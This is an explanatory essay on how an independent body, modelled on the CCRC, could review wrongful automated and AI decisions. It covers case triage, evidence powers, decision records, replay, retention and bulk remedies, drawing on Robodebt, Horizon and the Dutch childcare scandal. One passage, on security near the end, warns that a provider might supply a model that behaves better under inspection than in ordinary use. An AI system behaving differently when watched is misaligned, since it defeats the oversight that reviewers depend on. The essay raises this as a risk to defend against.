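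Handling applications in order of arrival is fair to individuals and difficult to manipulate, but it works badly for systemic errors. Fifty people with the same complaint would take up fifty places in the queue, and several investigators might each diagnose the same fault separately. It would be better to group applications by the fault they share and then rank the faults.

The ranking could depend on how badly the error hurts each person, how many people it affects, whether it is still happening, whether the harm can be undone, and how soon the evidence will disappear. These criteria often conflict, as three invented faults illustrate:

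| | Four-weekly wages | Fraud model and flatmates | Old insurance pricing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per person | £500 | About £2,600, plus the allowance | £60 |
| People affected | 200,000 | 4,000 | 2 million |
| Still happening? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can money undo it? | Mostly | Not if people lose their homes | Yes |
| Evidence at risk? | Not soon | The old model may be overwritten | The insurer deletes its records next year |

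If the body ranked errors only by total loss, the insurance error would come first at £120 million and the flatmate error last at about £10 million. That seems wrong, because a tenant facing eviction needs the allowance more urgently than a customer needs £60. A sensible body would give serious and irreversible harm extra weight, although people could reasonably disagree about how much.

The body could avoid some of the conflict by starting with the steps that need little work. On the day it learned of the faults, it could ask all three organisations to preserve their records, as the CCRC does when it screens a case. The age of the evidence would then matter less to the ranking. Nobody preserved the records in time in the Ridgewell cases. The body could also press the benefit agencies to stop making the mistakes before it worked out what they owed.

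The amount of work each correction takes matters too. The four-weekly fault might take one programmer a week to correct, while the flatmates' cases could take a team a year. It would be unreasonable to make 200,000 people wait until the harder job was finished.

If the body ranked faults and always put large groups first, it might never reach the case of someone like Marcus, whose problem affects nobody else. It could protect people like him by reserving part of its budget for individual applications. It could also reserve part for audits, which are otherwise easy to postpone because no applicant is waiting for them. The CCRC's DNA programme has its own funding, £750,000 in 2026–27, so it doesn't have to compete with ordinary casework for money.

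### The cost of reviewing everyone

A review body could not afford to investigate a large systemic error one person at a time. Robodebt produced roughly 470,000 debts that the Australian government later agreed to refund, because some people had more than one. At the CCRC's average cost of about £7,200 a case, reviewing them individually would come to about £3.4 billion:

470,000 × £7,200 = £3,384,000,000

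The scheme wrongly recovered about A$750 million, or around £375 million at A$2 to the pound. The reviews would cost about nine times that amount.

The comparison is a little unfair, because checking a debt is much simpler than investigating a murder conviction. Even so, if each review cost about £750, as in the DNA programme, the total would be about £350 million, almost as much as the scheme took. If a clerk could settle each debt for £50, the total would be £23.5 million. The cost depends much more on how long each case takes than on the size of the review body's budget.

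The cheapest approach would be to require the organisation that made the decisions to correct them, and have the review body check a sample of the corrections. Checking 300 corrected debts at £750 each would cost £225,000. If the body found no mistakes, it could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the corrections were wrong. But 1% of 470,000 debts is 4,700, so people would need a way to dispute their own correction.

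Assessing cases individually can cause long delays, as it did in the compensation scheme for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The scheme offered a flat €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim after a fairly short check, and a fuller assessment to parents who might have lost more. The flat payments went out much faster. The fuller assessments built up a long backlog, and many parents waited years for a decision about money they had lost because of the government's mistakes.

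Even with the flat payment, staff had to look at individual cases to decide who was a victim, and the money attracted many applicants who turned out not to qualify. The €30,000 was also more than some parents had lost and far less than others had. Dana's case would be easier because the agency knows exactly how much it failed to pay her. But if losing the money had led to an eviction, a computer could not work out what she was owed for that. The Dutch experience suggests immediately paying the part that is easy to calculate, while someone assesses the rest.

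### Could AI sort the cases?

If people can read only a small share of the decisions, software might help them choose which ones to read. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a program that looks for discrimination in individual decisions. It changes a rejected job applicant's recorded sex, race and age group to those of a more favoured group, then runs the hiring model again. If the model now accepts the applicant, the program flags the rejection. It can also rank decisions by how much the score changed.

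Barach tested the program on American census records, using a simple model he had trained to stand in for hiring software. About 130 of the 14,653 decisions in the test were harmful by the program's definition. Reviewers who read the top 5% of the ranking would find 55% of these, compared with 6% if they read the same number at random. The ranking was less help in finding the rest, since reviewers would have to read 54% of all the decisions, or nearly 8,000 files, to find 90% of the harmful ones.

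These results are probably too optimistic for a review body. The program both ranked the decisions and defined which ones were harmful, so the test doesn't show whether it can find independently confirmed errors. It also detects only the influences it is set up to look for. When Barach reversed every flagged decision, women's selection rate rose from 8% of men's to 45%, still well below the 80% that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. The remaining gap came from education and working hours, which the program treated as legitimate. A similar program looking for race and sex discrimination would have found nothing wrong with a model that marked down flatmates.

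A review body might instead train a model on its own past decisions to predict which applications deserve a full investigation, but this would be riskier. The CCRC refused Malkinson twice, so a model trained on its files from before 2023 would have learned to treat cases like his as weak. It might also learn that applications written by lawyers do better, and rank badly written ones at the bottom. Ines's agency made the same kind of mistake when it trained its fraud model on old investigations. The CCRC adopted a policy on its use of AI in 2025–26, but the automation it describes is for handling application forms, not choosing cases.

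The safest use of such a tool would be to move cases up the queue, never to reject them. The body would also need to keep checking the cases the tool ranked low. Suppose the tool ranks 10,000 applications, and staff read the top 1,000 and a random 300 of the other 9,000. If six of those 300 deserve an investigation, probably about 180 of the 9,000 do, though the true number could be from about 65 to 390. Staff could then look at what the six had in common. If none of the six applicants had a lawyer, for example, the tool might be ranking applications low because of how people wrote instead of what had happened to them.

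## What evidence would it need, and how could it get it?

To find out why Ines scored 86, an investigator would need the model that scored her, the information the agency fed into it, and the past fraud cases used to train it. If the agency keeps all of this on its own computers, a body with the CCRC's powers could demand it. If a software company runs the model for the agency, the same body might have to go to court first.

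### Public files and private ones

Section 17 of the Criminal Appeal Act 1995 gives the CCRC the power to obtain material from public bodies, and it overrides most kinds of secrecy. According to the CCRC, a public body cannot refuse a reasonable request on grounds of medical confidentiality, legal privilege, data protection or official secrecy. Once the body receives a notice, it must not destroy or alter the material. The power also covers connected cases, so the CCRC could obtain papers about a co-defendant who had never applied. An AI review body would constantly need records about people who had not applied, to compare the applicant with them.

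Section 18A gives the CCRC power over private companies and individuals. If a company refuses a voluntary request, the CCRC applies to the Central Criminal Court in London, where a judge can order access to anything that may assist the review. Disobeying the order is contempt of court, which makes it stronger in that respect than a section 17 notice. A public body that ignores a notice faces no automatic penalty, but the CCRC can complain, tell ministers, or ask a court to compel disclosure.

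Material requested under either power often arrives late. In the files that HMCPSI read, applicants' own lawyers held most of the private material, and the inspectors suggested that the CCRC could report slow lawyers to their professional regulators, but a software company usually has no such regulator. The CCRC has supported a fixed time limit for replies from public bodies. In October 2025 it held an event for the police about answering section 17 notices faster, and it plans to improve how it chases late replies.

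Section 17 also covers fewer organisations than it once did. Richard Foster, a former chair of the CCRC, told The Justice Gap that many had moved from the public to the private sector since the CCRC opened, so the section no longer applied to them.

The difference between the two powers would matter more for AI-driven decisions. In Marcus's case, a private company holds useful betting records, but the police hold most of the other evidence. In an AI case, a private provider may hold the model, and for a loan or a job application the deployer is often private too. Without their cooperation, an investigator might have only the rejection letter.

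One court order for access to a model could help thousands of people with the same problem, so going to court would be less of a burden than it sounds. Delay is the greater danger, because the provider might replace the model before the dispute is settled. A sensible arrangement would let the review body order any organisation, public or private, to preserve evidence immediately. The body could also demand access directly, and a company that objected would have a short time to ask a judge to limit the demand. The company, rather than the review body, would then have to start the court case.

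### What a decision record should contain

These powers are useful only if the evidence exists. A decision record is the stored information from which someone can reconstruct one past decision. For Ines, it would include:

| What to keep | In Ines's case | What it lets a reviewer check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with their sources and dates | Her household details as they stood that day | Whether the facts were wrong or out of date |
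| System version | The exact model, and the software that prepared her data for it | Which other people the same fault affected |
| Settings | How the system handled missing answers, and any random choices | Whether running it again should give the same result |
| Threshold | The agency investigates anyone scoring 80 or more | How close she came to being left alone |
| Output | A score of 86 | Whether the letter matched the result |
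| What the official saw and did | The score without reasons, forty seconds, one click | Whether a person really made the decision |
| Later changes | The debt, any correction and any payment | What the agency owes her |

If the system uses a language model, the record also needs to include the prompt, the written instructions that the deployer gives the model along with each case. A deployer can greatly change the results by rewording one sentence, even if the provider has not altered the model.

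Organisations often forget to record what the official saw. Suppose the agency's screen showed Ines's score in red above a "confirm" button, with her tenancy agreement three clicks away. A log that recorded only "human review completed" would not show that the official never opened the agreement.

The record also has to be trustworthy. Fujitsu could alter a branch's Horizon accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing, so even a complete set of accounts could be unreliable. One safeguard is to calculate a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and deposit it with someone outside the organisation. The fingerprint can reveal later tampering, but it cannot show that the original record was correct.

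### Running the decision again

Replaying a decision means putting the same inputs through the same system and checking whether it gives the same output. For Ines, an engineer would restore her data as it stood in October 2026, load the model version that scored her, apply the same settings and run the model. If it gives her original score of 86, the record is probably complete, and the engineer can start changing one detail at a time to see what drove the score. A different score, such as 61, means something in the record is missing or wrong.

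By replaying the decision in Dana's case, the engineer could watch the software place her second payday in May, then compare that step with the law. A successful replay would not show that the decision was correct, because the software would reach the same £1,800 total every time.

The first of three common obstacles is that the model may no longer exist. Many deployers use a model over the internet and never have a copy, so they cannot run it again once the provider retires it. Someone might train a replacement from the same data and code, but it could score borderline cases differently.

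Updated data causes a similar problem. If Ines's flatmate moves out in December and the agency overwrites the flatmate's old address, a replay in January will treat Ines as living alone. Her score may fall, and the agency might conclude that the model was never at fault.

The third obstacle is randomness. Language models usually choose each word partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Providers can turn this off, but answers may still vary slightly because of how their servers group and process requests.

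Suppose an agency uses a language model to recommend whether to stop someone's allowance, and for one claimant the model outputs "stop" in 30% of runs. If the first output was "stop", a single replay has a 70% chance of producing the opposite, but that would not prove that the record of the first run was false. Running the case 200 times would put the rate of "stop" at about 30%, plus or minus six percentage points. That would be useful evidence, because an agency would find it hard to defend taking away someone's income on a recommendation that the model makes in a minority of runs.

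A reviewer can often correct one decision without replaying it. Ines's tenancy agreement would probably be enough to restore her allowance even if the agency had deleted the model. Replay matters more for finding the cause of an error and the other people affected, and finding these is the main reason for having a review body.

### Six months of logs

The EU's AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The Act does not list exactly what most of those logs must contain, so a surviving log might still lack some of the items in the table above. Providers must keep the technical documentation, which describes the system in general, for ten years. In 2030 an investigator might therefore have a good description of the model but no record of what it did in Ines's case.

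Past errors took longer than six months to come to light:

| System | In use from | Early official finding of a shared fault | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Late 2013 | A judge's ruling, July 2014 | About nine months |
| Robodebt | 2015 | Tribunal decisions, from 2016 | About a year |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013 | Ombudsman's report, 2017 | About four years |
| Horizon | 1999 | High Court judgment, 2019 | About 20 years |

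The usual delay is probably shorter than in these well-known scandals, because faults fixed within a week rarely become scandals. A continuing fault also keeps producing new logs. In 2019 an investigator with six months of Horizon logs might still have found a bug, but could not have used them to check a shortfall from 2005. Deleting old logs therefore harms the earliest victims most.

Criminal justice has had the same problem with physical evidence. In England and Wales, the police generally have to keep relevant material until a convicted prisoner leaves custody, or for only six months after conviction if there was no custodial sentence. The Justice Gap reports that when campaigners asked all 43 forces about their retention policy, just two identified it correctly. It also quotes a description of the system as an "opaque, unaudited landscape". The Law Commission has included the retention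 of evidence after trial in its review of appeals.

Andrew Malkinson was lucky that a separate forensic archive still had samples from the victim's clothing, which the police had not kept. Scientists tested those samples. Nobody in 2004 could have known which samples would matter or what tests would be possible. Similarly, the agency that scored Ines does not know which of her details someone will want to check in 2032.

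It would be sensible to keep records of consequential decisions for ten years, the same period as the technical documentation. This need not be expensive. If each record takes up 10 kilobytes and an organisation makes a million decisions a year, ten years of records would occupy about 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Scanned documents would take more room. The organisation would also need to keep one sealed copy of each version of the model for as long as it keeps records of any decision made with that version, but one copy could serve a million people.

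Someone has to know what is in the archive. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) tells its staff to keep accurate lists of what they give the CCRC, stating whether each item is a copy or an original. The CCRC sends its orders to preserve material to a designated officer at CPS headquarters. An AI equivalent would be a register of model versions and their dates of use, with a named person responsible for stopping routine deletion when the review body asks.

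### What each level of access can reveal

An investigator does not always need to see everything. It helps to distinguish five levels of access, because each can reveal some errors and miss others:

| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Past outputs | One group gets worse results than another | Why that happened |
| Test queries | Changing one detail changes the result | Whether that detail ought to matter |
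| Code and internal model | A rule that contradicts the law, or a hidden setting | Mistakes in the examples a model learned from |
| Training data | Biased or wrongly labelled examples | How staff use the results |
| Staff interviews and documents | What people knew, and whether officials really check | Technical faults that nobody noticed |

Past outputs can be enough to prove a case. The American employment regulator, the EEOC, sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software rejected older applicants. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. The first clue came when a rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview.

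Test queries would also help Dana. An investigator could rerun her case with the same wages but with one payday moved from 31 May to 1 June. If her benefit came back, that would strongly suggest that the software was counting wages by the date they were paid. Reading the relevant code would show for certain whether it was.

A learned model's internal workings are usually less helpful, because they are large quantities of numbers rather than rules a lawyer could compare with a statute. In Ines's case, the investigator would need the training data. Test queries would show that living in a shared flat raises her score, but the agency could reply that people in shared flats do commit more fraud. Only the old cases in the training data would show that past investigators had mistaken flatmates for couples.

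Interviews and internal documents can reveal things that no technical test could, such as that managers had known about a fault for years. The most damaging evidence about Robodebt included the 2014 legal advice, which the Ombudsman's office never received. In the Horizon cases, the CCRC met a whistleblower from Fujitsu.

Demanding all five kinds of evidence in every case would be wasteful. A review body could preserve everything at the start, examine outputs and test queries first, and ask for more if those left a question unanswered. It should still record its reasons for not asking for more, as Henley recommended for police files.

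### Why an explanation rarely proves a mistake

A review body would probably need more than an organisation's explanation of a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual kinds of explanation rarely prove that a particular decision was wrong. To show this, they trained a simple model on 1,000 old German loan records. The model refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 marks but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382, and it seems absurd that asking for more should help.

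The model has clearly made a mistake, but perhaps not in this applicant's case. Perhaps it should have accepted both requests or refused both, and the explanation gives no way to tell which. The researchers deliberately used a crude model that was right only 68% of the time, when accepting everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. A bank's model would probably produce fewer absurdities, but the problem of locating a mistake would remain.

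In an example from their paper, each applicant has a score *x* between 0 and 1, which is also their true probability of repaying. The lender wants to accept anyone whose probability is above 0.5. But its model estimates the probability as 2*x* for scores below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* for the rest, so its estimate is wrong for almost everyone.

In a slightly adapted version of the example, Anna has a score of 0.20 and Ben has a score of 0.80:

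| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of repaying | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Model's estimate | 2 × 0.20 = 0.40 | 2 − 2 × 0.80 = 0.40 |
| Model's decision | Refuse | Refuse |
| Correct decision | Refuse | Accept |
| Similar applicant the model accepts | Score 0.26, estimate 0.52 | Score 0.74, estimate 0.52 |
| Correct decision for the similar applicant | Refuse | Accept |

Anna and Ben can each point to a very similar applicant whom the model accepted, and both are right that such similar people should get the same answer. But the lender wronged only Ben. In Anna's case, the model's mistake was to accept the other applicant. Ben's explanation looks odder than Anna's, because a lower score would have got him the loan, but he still can't tell whether the lender is too strict with him or too lenient with the other applicant. To find out, someone would need evidence about who repays.

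Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can do more. The first is proof that the decider used a wrong fact, along with a test showing that the correct fact would have changed the result. To get it, people would need to see the data held about them and try different inputs. Dana could use it to challenge the £1,800 figure, but only after someone had shown that the law counts wages by when she did the work.

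The second is relevant evidence that the model never used. If a model flags a student's essay for cheating, the student could produce earlier drafts. Ines could produce her tenancy agreement and bank statements showing that she and her flatmate keep their money separate.

The third kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers they start with. Suppose the agency trains 100 models in the same way, varying only such choices, and 65 flag Ines while 35 do not. If her details really justified flagging her, 35 of the models are wrong about her. If they didn't, 65 are wrong. So a model picked at random from the group has at least a 35% chance of being wrong. In general:

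chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share that flag her) and (share that do not)

This is a lower limit, and it assumes that Ines's details are accurate. It would also not detect the actual fault in her case. The agency would train all 100 models on the same mistaken investigations, so they might all flag her, in which case the lower limit would be zero. Agreement between the models is weak evidence that they are right.

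The researchers assume that the decider wants to get the answer right and will change its mind when it sees good evidence. They leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict. A review body could do both, but it would have to decide how much evidence it needs to overturn a decision.

### A right to test the system

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes giving people a right to test the system themselves. He argues that people who receive an explanation can still fail when they try to challenge a decision, because they have no evidence, nowhere to take it, no clear standard to meet, or no remedy if they win. He says most regulation deals only with the lack of an explanation.

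One researcher collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025 and recorded how much evidence the challengers obtained. Among the disputes that had ended, challengers who got some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93%), while those who got none succeeded in one of 11. Six of the eight cases that failed despite access involved online platforms, which an American law shields from liability for what users post. Good explanations seemed to make little difference, since all four challengers who received detailed explanations but no evidence lost.

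These figures probably exaggerate the value of access. Stewart acknowledges that lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and that judges may order more disclosure when a claim already looks strong. He also counted challengers in borderline cases as having partial access if they could make a specific claim about how the system behaved, and as having none if their claim was general. People with specific claims would tend to win more often regardless of access.

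The data also warrant some caution. Stewart did all the coding himself, and his tables give slightly different counts of the cases that had ended. He says the challengers in a dispute over LinkedIn's salary estimates had evidence and lost, but his list of cases records them as having no access. He counts Amazon's decision to abandon a hiring tool as a success, although it followed an internal audit rather than a legal challenge by a rejected applicant. The study supports the claim that people without evidence rarely win in court, but it does not show how many more would win if they had it.

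Under his proposal, someone who receives a bad decision would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the system. They could make up to 50 queries, changing details to see how the score changed, but they could not see the code. A standard set of 10 to 15 queries would check for common kinds of discrimination. The organisation would have to use the version that made the decision for the test and keep its logs for three years. If it had not kept that version, the presumption would favour the person challenging the decision.

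In Stewart's invented example, a hiring system rejects Maria, who is 58, because she scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. The test would be good grounds for asking questions, but it is not conclusive. Maria's application also mentions 25 years of experience, which is odd for someone who graduated in 2011, and a model can behave unpredictably when given inconsistent details.

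Fifty queries would do more to help Maria than to find a systemic error. To find one, a review body could run the same test on all 4,000 flatmates whom Ines's agency flagged, changing only the living arrangements in their records and counting how many scores fell below the threshold. It could then check a sample of the original cases to see whether those people had done anything wrong.

The presumption about missing versions would give deployers a good reason to keep records, but a small employer might lose a case because a provider had deleted a model that the employer never had. Stewart suggests using contracts to pass the duties on to outside suppliers. A law requiring the provider to preserve the model would be safer, since a small employer has little power to negotiate with a large software company.

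### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Companies have a reasonable interest in keeping competitors from copying their models, but secrecy can also prevent anyone from finding a mistake. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a defendant's risk score at sentencing, even though the company that produced it kept secret how it weighted the factors. Loomis could check some of the answers about him but not how they produced the score.

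Courts have disagreed about how much secrecy to allow. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey court ordered a company to let defence experts examine the source code of its DNA analysis software under a protective order restricting what they could do with it. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a conviction although the defence had not seen the code for the same software. Stewart's reference list describes *Wakefield* as requiring disclosure, which is another reason to check his entries individually.

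A company cannot use secrecy to resist a section 18A order from the CCRC. It can require the CCRC to ask for its consent before passing the material on, but the company must not refuse unreasonably. CCRC staff who disclose information without authority commit a criminal offence punishable by a fine (CCRC, 2025). A body reviewing AI decisions could adopt a similar compromise, inspecting a model in confidence and publishing its findings but not the code.

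If the review body inspects the model confidentially and concludes that it is sound, Ines has to trust experts whose evidence she has not seen. The body could reduce this problem by letting her own expert examine the same material under the same duty of confidence. It should also publish its method and results in enough detail for other experts to criticise them.

Privacy is a harder objection, because investigating one person's score may involve thousands of other people's files. The CCRC's legal powers override data protection law, but HMCPSI notes that the CCRC gets medical records only with the applicant's permission. A review body could hardly ask permission from everyone in a training set, but it could replace names with codes, take only the details it needed, and record who looked at each file.

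Keeping records for ten years also creates risks for the people it is meant to help. Someone wrongly flagged for fraud may not want the agency to keep the score for a decade. The agency could store old records separately and use them only for review, not for new decisions. Those records could still leak, so a limited archive is safer than keeping everything.

A review body that collected models and personal data from hundreds of organisations would also be an attractive target for hackers. The CCRC already lists cyber incidents and data leaks among its main risks. Investigators could avoid holding copies by working on the provider's premises, but the provider would then control the equipment and could watch what they tested. It might also show them a model that behaved better under inspection than in ordinary use, as some car makers' vehicles did in emissions tests. Rerunning a random selection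 of past decisions would help detect a substituted model, which would probably fail to reproduce some of the original scores.

With fraud detection, people could also use test queries to learn how to avoid getting caught. Stewart would therefore let only a licensed representative query the model for someone like Ines, possibly after a delay. A review body could take on that role, since its investigators could test thousands of variations without showing anyone how to evade detection. It would still have to tell Ines enough to answer the accusation against her, even if some of that information would also help a fraudster.

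## When should it reopen AI decisions, and what could it order?

A review body needs less evidence to reopen a decision than to overturn it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) calls these two thresholds the triggering standard and the overturn standard. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows "a serious possibility of error", and the overturn standard if it justifies reversing the decision. The amount of evidence required depends on the setting, since a court expects more than a customer service desk does.

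In one of their examples, a bank's automated system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debts are too high for her income. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who spends more than 40% of their income on debt. Aisha earns £3,000 a month, and the bank's records show debt payments of £1,350, which is 45%. But she has just paid off a car loan that cost her £300 a month, so the true figure is 35%.

A letter from the car lender should be enough to start a review but not to overturn the refusal, because Aisha may have since borrowed elsewhere, or the bank may have had a second reason to refuse her. A reviewer would check her current debts, correct the record and run the application again. If the system now accepts her, she has met the overturn standard.

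Aisha would have to show how the bank's software treats corrected data before she had access to that software if the body demanded that much evidence at the start. If the body used only the lower standard, the bank would have to lend to anyone with a plausible letter.

### Three possible thresholds

Under the real possibility test, the CCRC decides whether to refer a case by predicting what a court would do. An AI review body could do the same, or it could reopen a decision whenever it thought an error might have occurred, without predicting a court's view. It could also reopen a system's decisions once an audit found an error rate above a set level, such as 2%, a threshold with no equivalent in criminal justice.

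All three have trouble with a biased model that reached the right result. Suppose a lender's model takes points off applicants from certain postcodes where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. Omar lives in one of them, but he missed six loan payments last year, and the model would have refused him wherever he lived. A body that predicted court rulings might well leave his case closed, because a judge could ask what difference the postcode had made. An audit that counted wrong results would not count his refusal. If the body relied on its own view, it would have to decide whether a wrong method is an error when the result is right.

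Huang and Grote point out that a model can harm a group unjustly without harming every member of it. This is a reason to have one standard for reopening a case and another for changing its outcome. The postcode penalty should be enough to reopen Omar's case, because nobody can know whether it affected the decision until someone reruns the model without it. If the new result is also a refusal, the refusal should stand. The lender would still have to remove the penalty and look for the applicants it did affect, and Omar might have a separate claim under discrimination law.

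An accurate model that makes a few severe errors is a problem mainly for the error-rate threshold. Suppose a model sets home-care hours for 100,000 disabled people and gets 99.8% of them right. Of its 200 errors, 20 leave someone unable to get out of bed. The error rate is 0.2%, a tenth of the level that would start a review. Legislators could give severe errors more weight. If each of the 20 counted as 100 ordinary errors, the weighted rate would be just over the limit:

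(180 + 20 × 100) / 100,000 = 2.18%

But the result would then depend on who chose the number 100.

A body that formed its own view could reopen any of the 20 cases as soon as someone applied, however accurate the model was in general. Huang and Grote describe a vegan whom a model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue because vegan diets are often low in iron. But he has a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. Even if the model is right about 95% of people, he has good reason to think he is among the other 5%.

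Predicting how judges would rule is least useful when nobody can reconstruct the decision. Judges usually let a decision stand unless someone proves it wrong, so a body that relied on this prediction would turn the case away, and a deployer could protect its decisions by deleting the records. An audit may be impossible if the model no longer exists. A body that instead relied on its own view of the decision could hardly rule out an error, so it might have to reopen every decision with a missing record.

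The body should probably rely on its own view when deciding applications. A high error rate could also justify an own-motion inquiry, which the body opens without an application. It should never turn an applicant away because the error rate is low. Prediction would be useful later, when the body chooses between a tribunal and another remedy.

### Who has to prove what when the records are gone?

Huang and Grote note that the person affected normally has to find the error in a decision, while developers have to show that the model is reliable in general. This division is reasonable if the person has records to check. According to the Australian Senate, people who disputed a debt under Robodebt had to supply documents to refute it, though some of the debts were several years old.

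If a deployer cannot reconstruct a decision, it should have to justify the result in some other way, because it chose which records to keep. If the person affected had to prove the error instead, keeping fewer records would protect the deployer.

An organisation could justify the result without rerunning the model. If Ines's agency had deleted the model that scored her, it could still try to show from other evidence that her flatmate was her partner. If it failed, it would have to cancel the debt. The consequence should be milder for a refused loan, because a missing record is not evidence that the applicant can afford to repay. The lender would have to decide again using up-to-date information, without counting the old refusal against the applicant.

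Deployers could fairly object that records are sometimes lost innocently, and that an applicant might wait for this to happen before complaining. The burden of proof should therefore depend on the age of the decision. If the law required deployers to keep decision records for ten years, a record missing within that time would count against the deployer. After ten years, the applicant would first have to produce some evidence of an error. A confirmed fault in the version of the system that made the decision should be enough, since few people keep payslips for that long.

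The British government considered a similar shift for the Post Office convictions. Alex Chalk, then Lord Chancellor, looked carefully at a model that would have presumed the convictions were tainted (Legal Futures, *Lawyers “split” on Post Office exoneration bill, Chalk acknowledges*). Tierney (2024), in *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024*, suggests that Parliament could have made prosecutors prove beyond reasonable doubt that any conviction should stand. Parliament instead quashed the convictions itself.

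### What could the body order?

The body would have seven main remedies to choose from, some of which it could combine:

| Remedy | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The agency repays Ines without a legal dispute | The agency can refuse |
| Referral to a court or tribunal | A judge hears both sides and makes a binding decision | It is slow, and many private decisions have no tribunal |
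| Binding reversal | Ines gets her allowance back at once | The same body investigates and judges |
| Order to re-decide without the system | Someone looks at Ines's evidence | It takes a lot of work, and people make mistakes too |
| Suspension of the system | No more flatmates get false scores | It does nothing about past decisions |
| Compensation | Ines recovers the cost of an eviction | Someone has to assess each loss |
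| Bulk remedy | One order or law corrects every decision affected by the error | It can include people who were not wronged |

A binding reversal would suit Ines, but it would combine the two jobs that Parliament separated when it created the CCRC. The review body could instead make its reversal binding unless the agency appealed to a tribunal within, say, 28 days. The agency would then have to bring the case, and Ines could receive her allowance in the meantime.

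Orders to re-decide are harder to use at scale. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's report *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (Manthorpe, 2021), Australian officials investigated about 20,000 of the highest-risk files a year by hand before Robodebt. At that pace, redoing the 470,000 debts that the government later agreed to refund or cancel would have taken more than 23 years. The same officials might also repeat the original mistake. Ines's agency trained its model on human investigations that had confused flatmates with couples, so removing the model would not be enough to correct the error.

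When a fault is found, the review body should usually order a temporary freeze first. Australia stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, but Services Australia, the agency then responsible, did not immediately stop collecting all the existing ones. Manthorpe thought it should have frozen them all and restarted collection only on those that turned out not to depend on averaging. A freeze delays the collection of genuine debts, but continued collection can leave someone who owes nothing without rent money.

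Most of these remedies correct either the result or the system. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues for "remedies that fix both outcomes and rules". In Dana's case, that would mean repaying her for May and changing the software before the next month with two paydays.

A new decision may come too late for a rejected job applicant because someone else has the job. The body could order the employer to consider her fairly for the next vacancy, and to compensate her if she had a good chance of getting the first one.

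### How three bulk remedies worked

Governments used bulk remedies after all three large scandals below. Each remedy corrected far more decisions than individual appeals had, but finding and paying the people affected took years.

| | Post Office convictions | Robodebt debts | Michigan fraud findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions stopped | By 2015 | November 2019 | August 2015 |
| Bulk correction | May 2024 | From July 2020 | Completed August 2017 |
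| Decisions corrected | Over 2,100 convictions | About 470,000 debts | 43,928 findings |
| Later compensation | £305 million paid by March 2026 | A$112 million in 2022; A$475 million more approved in 2026 | US$20 million approved in January 2024 |

UK Parliament's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* quashed the convictions on 24 May 2024, the day it became law, without requiring anyone to show that Horizon had caused the shortfall. It covers people whom the Post Office or the Crown Prosecution Service prosecuted in England and Wales, with a similar rule for Northern Ireland. The alleged offence had to be theft, fraud, false accounting or something similar, and had to date from between September 1996 and December 2018. It also had to be connected with the person's work in a post office business that used Horizon.

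The convictions were quashed in a day, but the government did not know exactly whose they were. Officials compared police, court, tax and Post Office records to find out, but inconsistencies between the records slowed the work, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025). Officials could not trace a conviction for 40 of the first 944 records because those records lacked details such as a full name or date of birth.

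By October 2025 officials had considered 1,002 people, found that the Act had cleared 611 of them, and written to 574. A minister gave most of these figures in the Business and Trade Committee's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2026), a transcript of evidence to MPs. Officials had at first wrongly ruled out about 30 people. One of them, Mrs Eaton, never got the letter that should have told her what further evidence they needed. The minister put the error rate at 3% by dividing the 30 by everyone considered, but it is about 5% of the people who turned out to qualify. The 5% figure is more useful for someone wrongly left out, and it could rise if more of them come forward.

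Compensation took even longer. By January 2026, only 450 of the 611 people had received a full and final payment. Claimants could accept a fixed £600,000 or ask for an individual assessment, with three months to return to the fixed offer. The Dutch childcare scheme offered a similar choice, but being able to switch back makes this one less risky.

The Act also covered only one product, so people convicted because of Capture, the Post Office's earlier software, still depend on the CCRC to review their cases one at a time. The CCRC told MPs in a letter, summarised in Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Criminal Cases Review Commission* (2026), that it uses its legal powers to ask the Post Office and courts for decades-old files. Some of the people convicted died before anyone applied to the CCRC on their behalf.

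Australia's correction was faster because it mostly involved money. The government announced in May 2020 that it would refund or cancel the Robodebt debts, and refunds began that July. Current claimants were easier to reach than the 147,000 former ones, who had to confirm their details online. About 132,600 had done so by early November, according to the Australian Government (2021). The agency had not recorded which debts relied on averaging, so staff first had to identify them. The refunds covered only debts raised since 2015, although officials had sometimes used averaging before then.

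Refunds did not compensate people for the harm the debts had caused. A court approved a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021, but the royal commission later published documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In June 2026, with both sides' agreement, the Federal Court of Australia set aside the earlier approval and approved another A$475 million (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). According to SBS, about 125,000 people had registered for a share.

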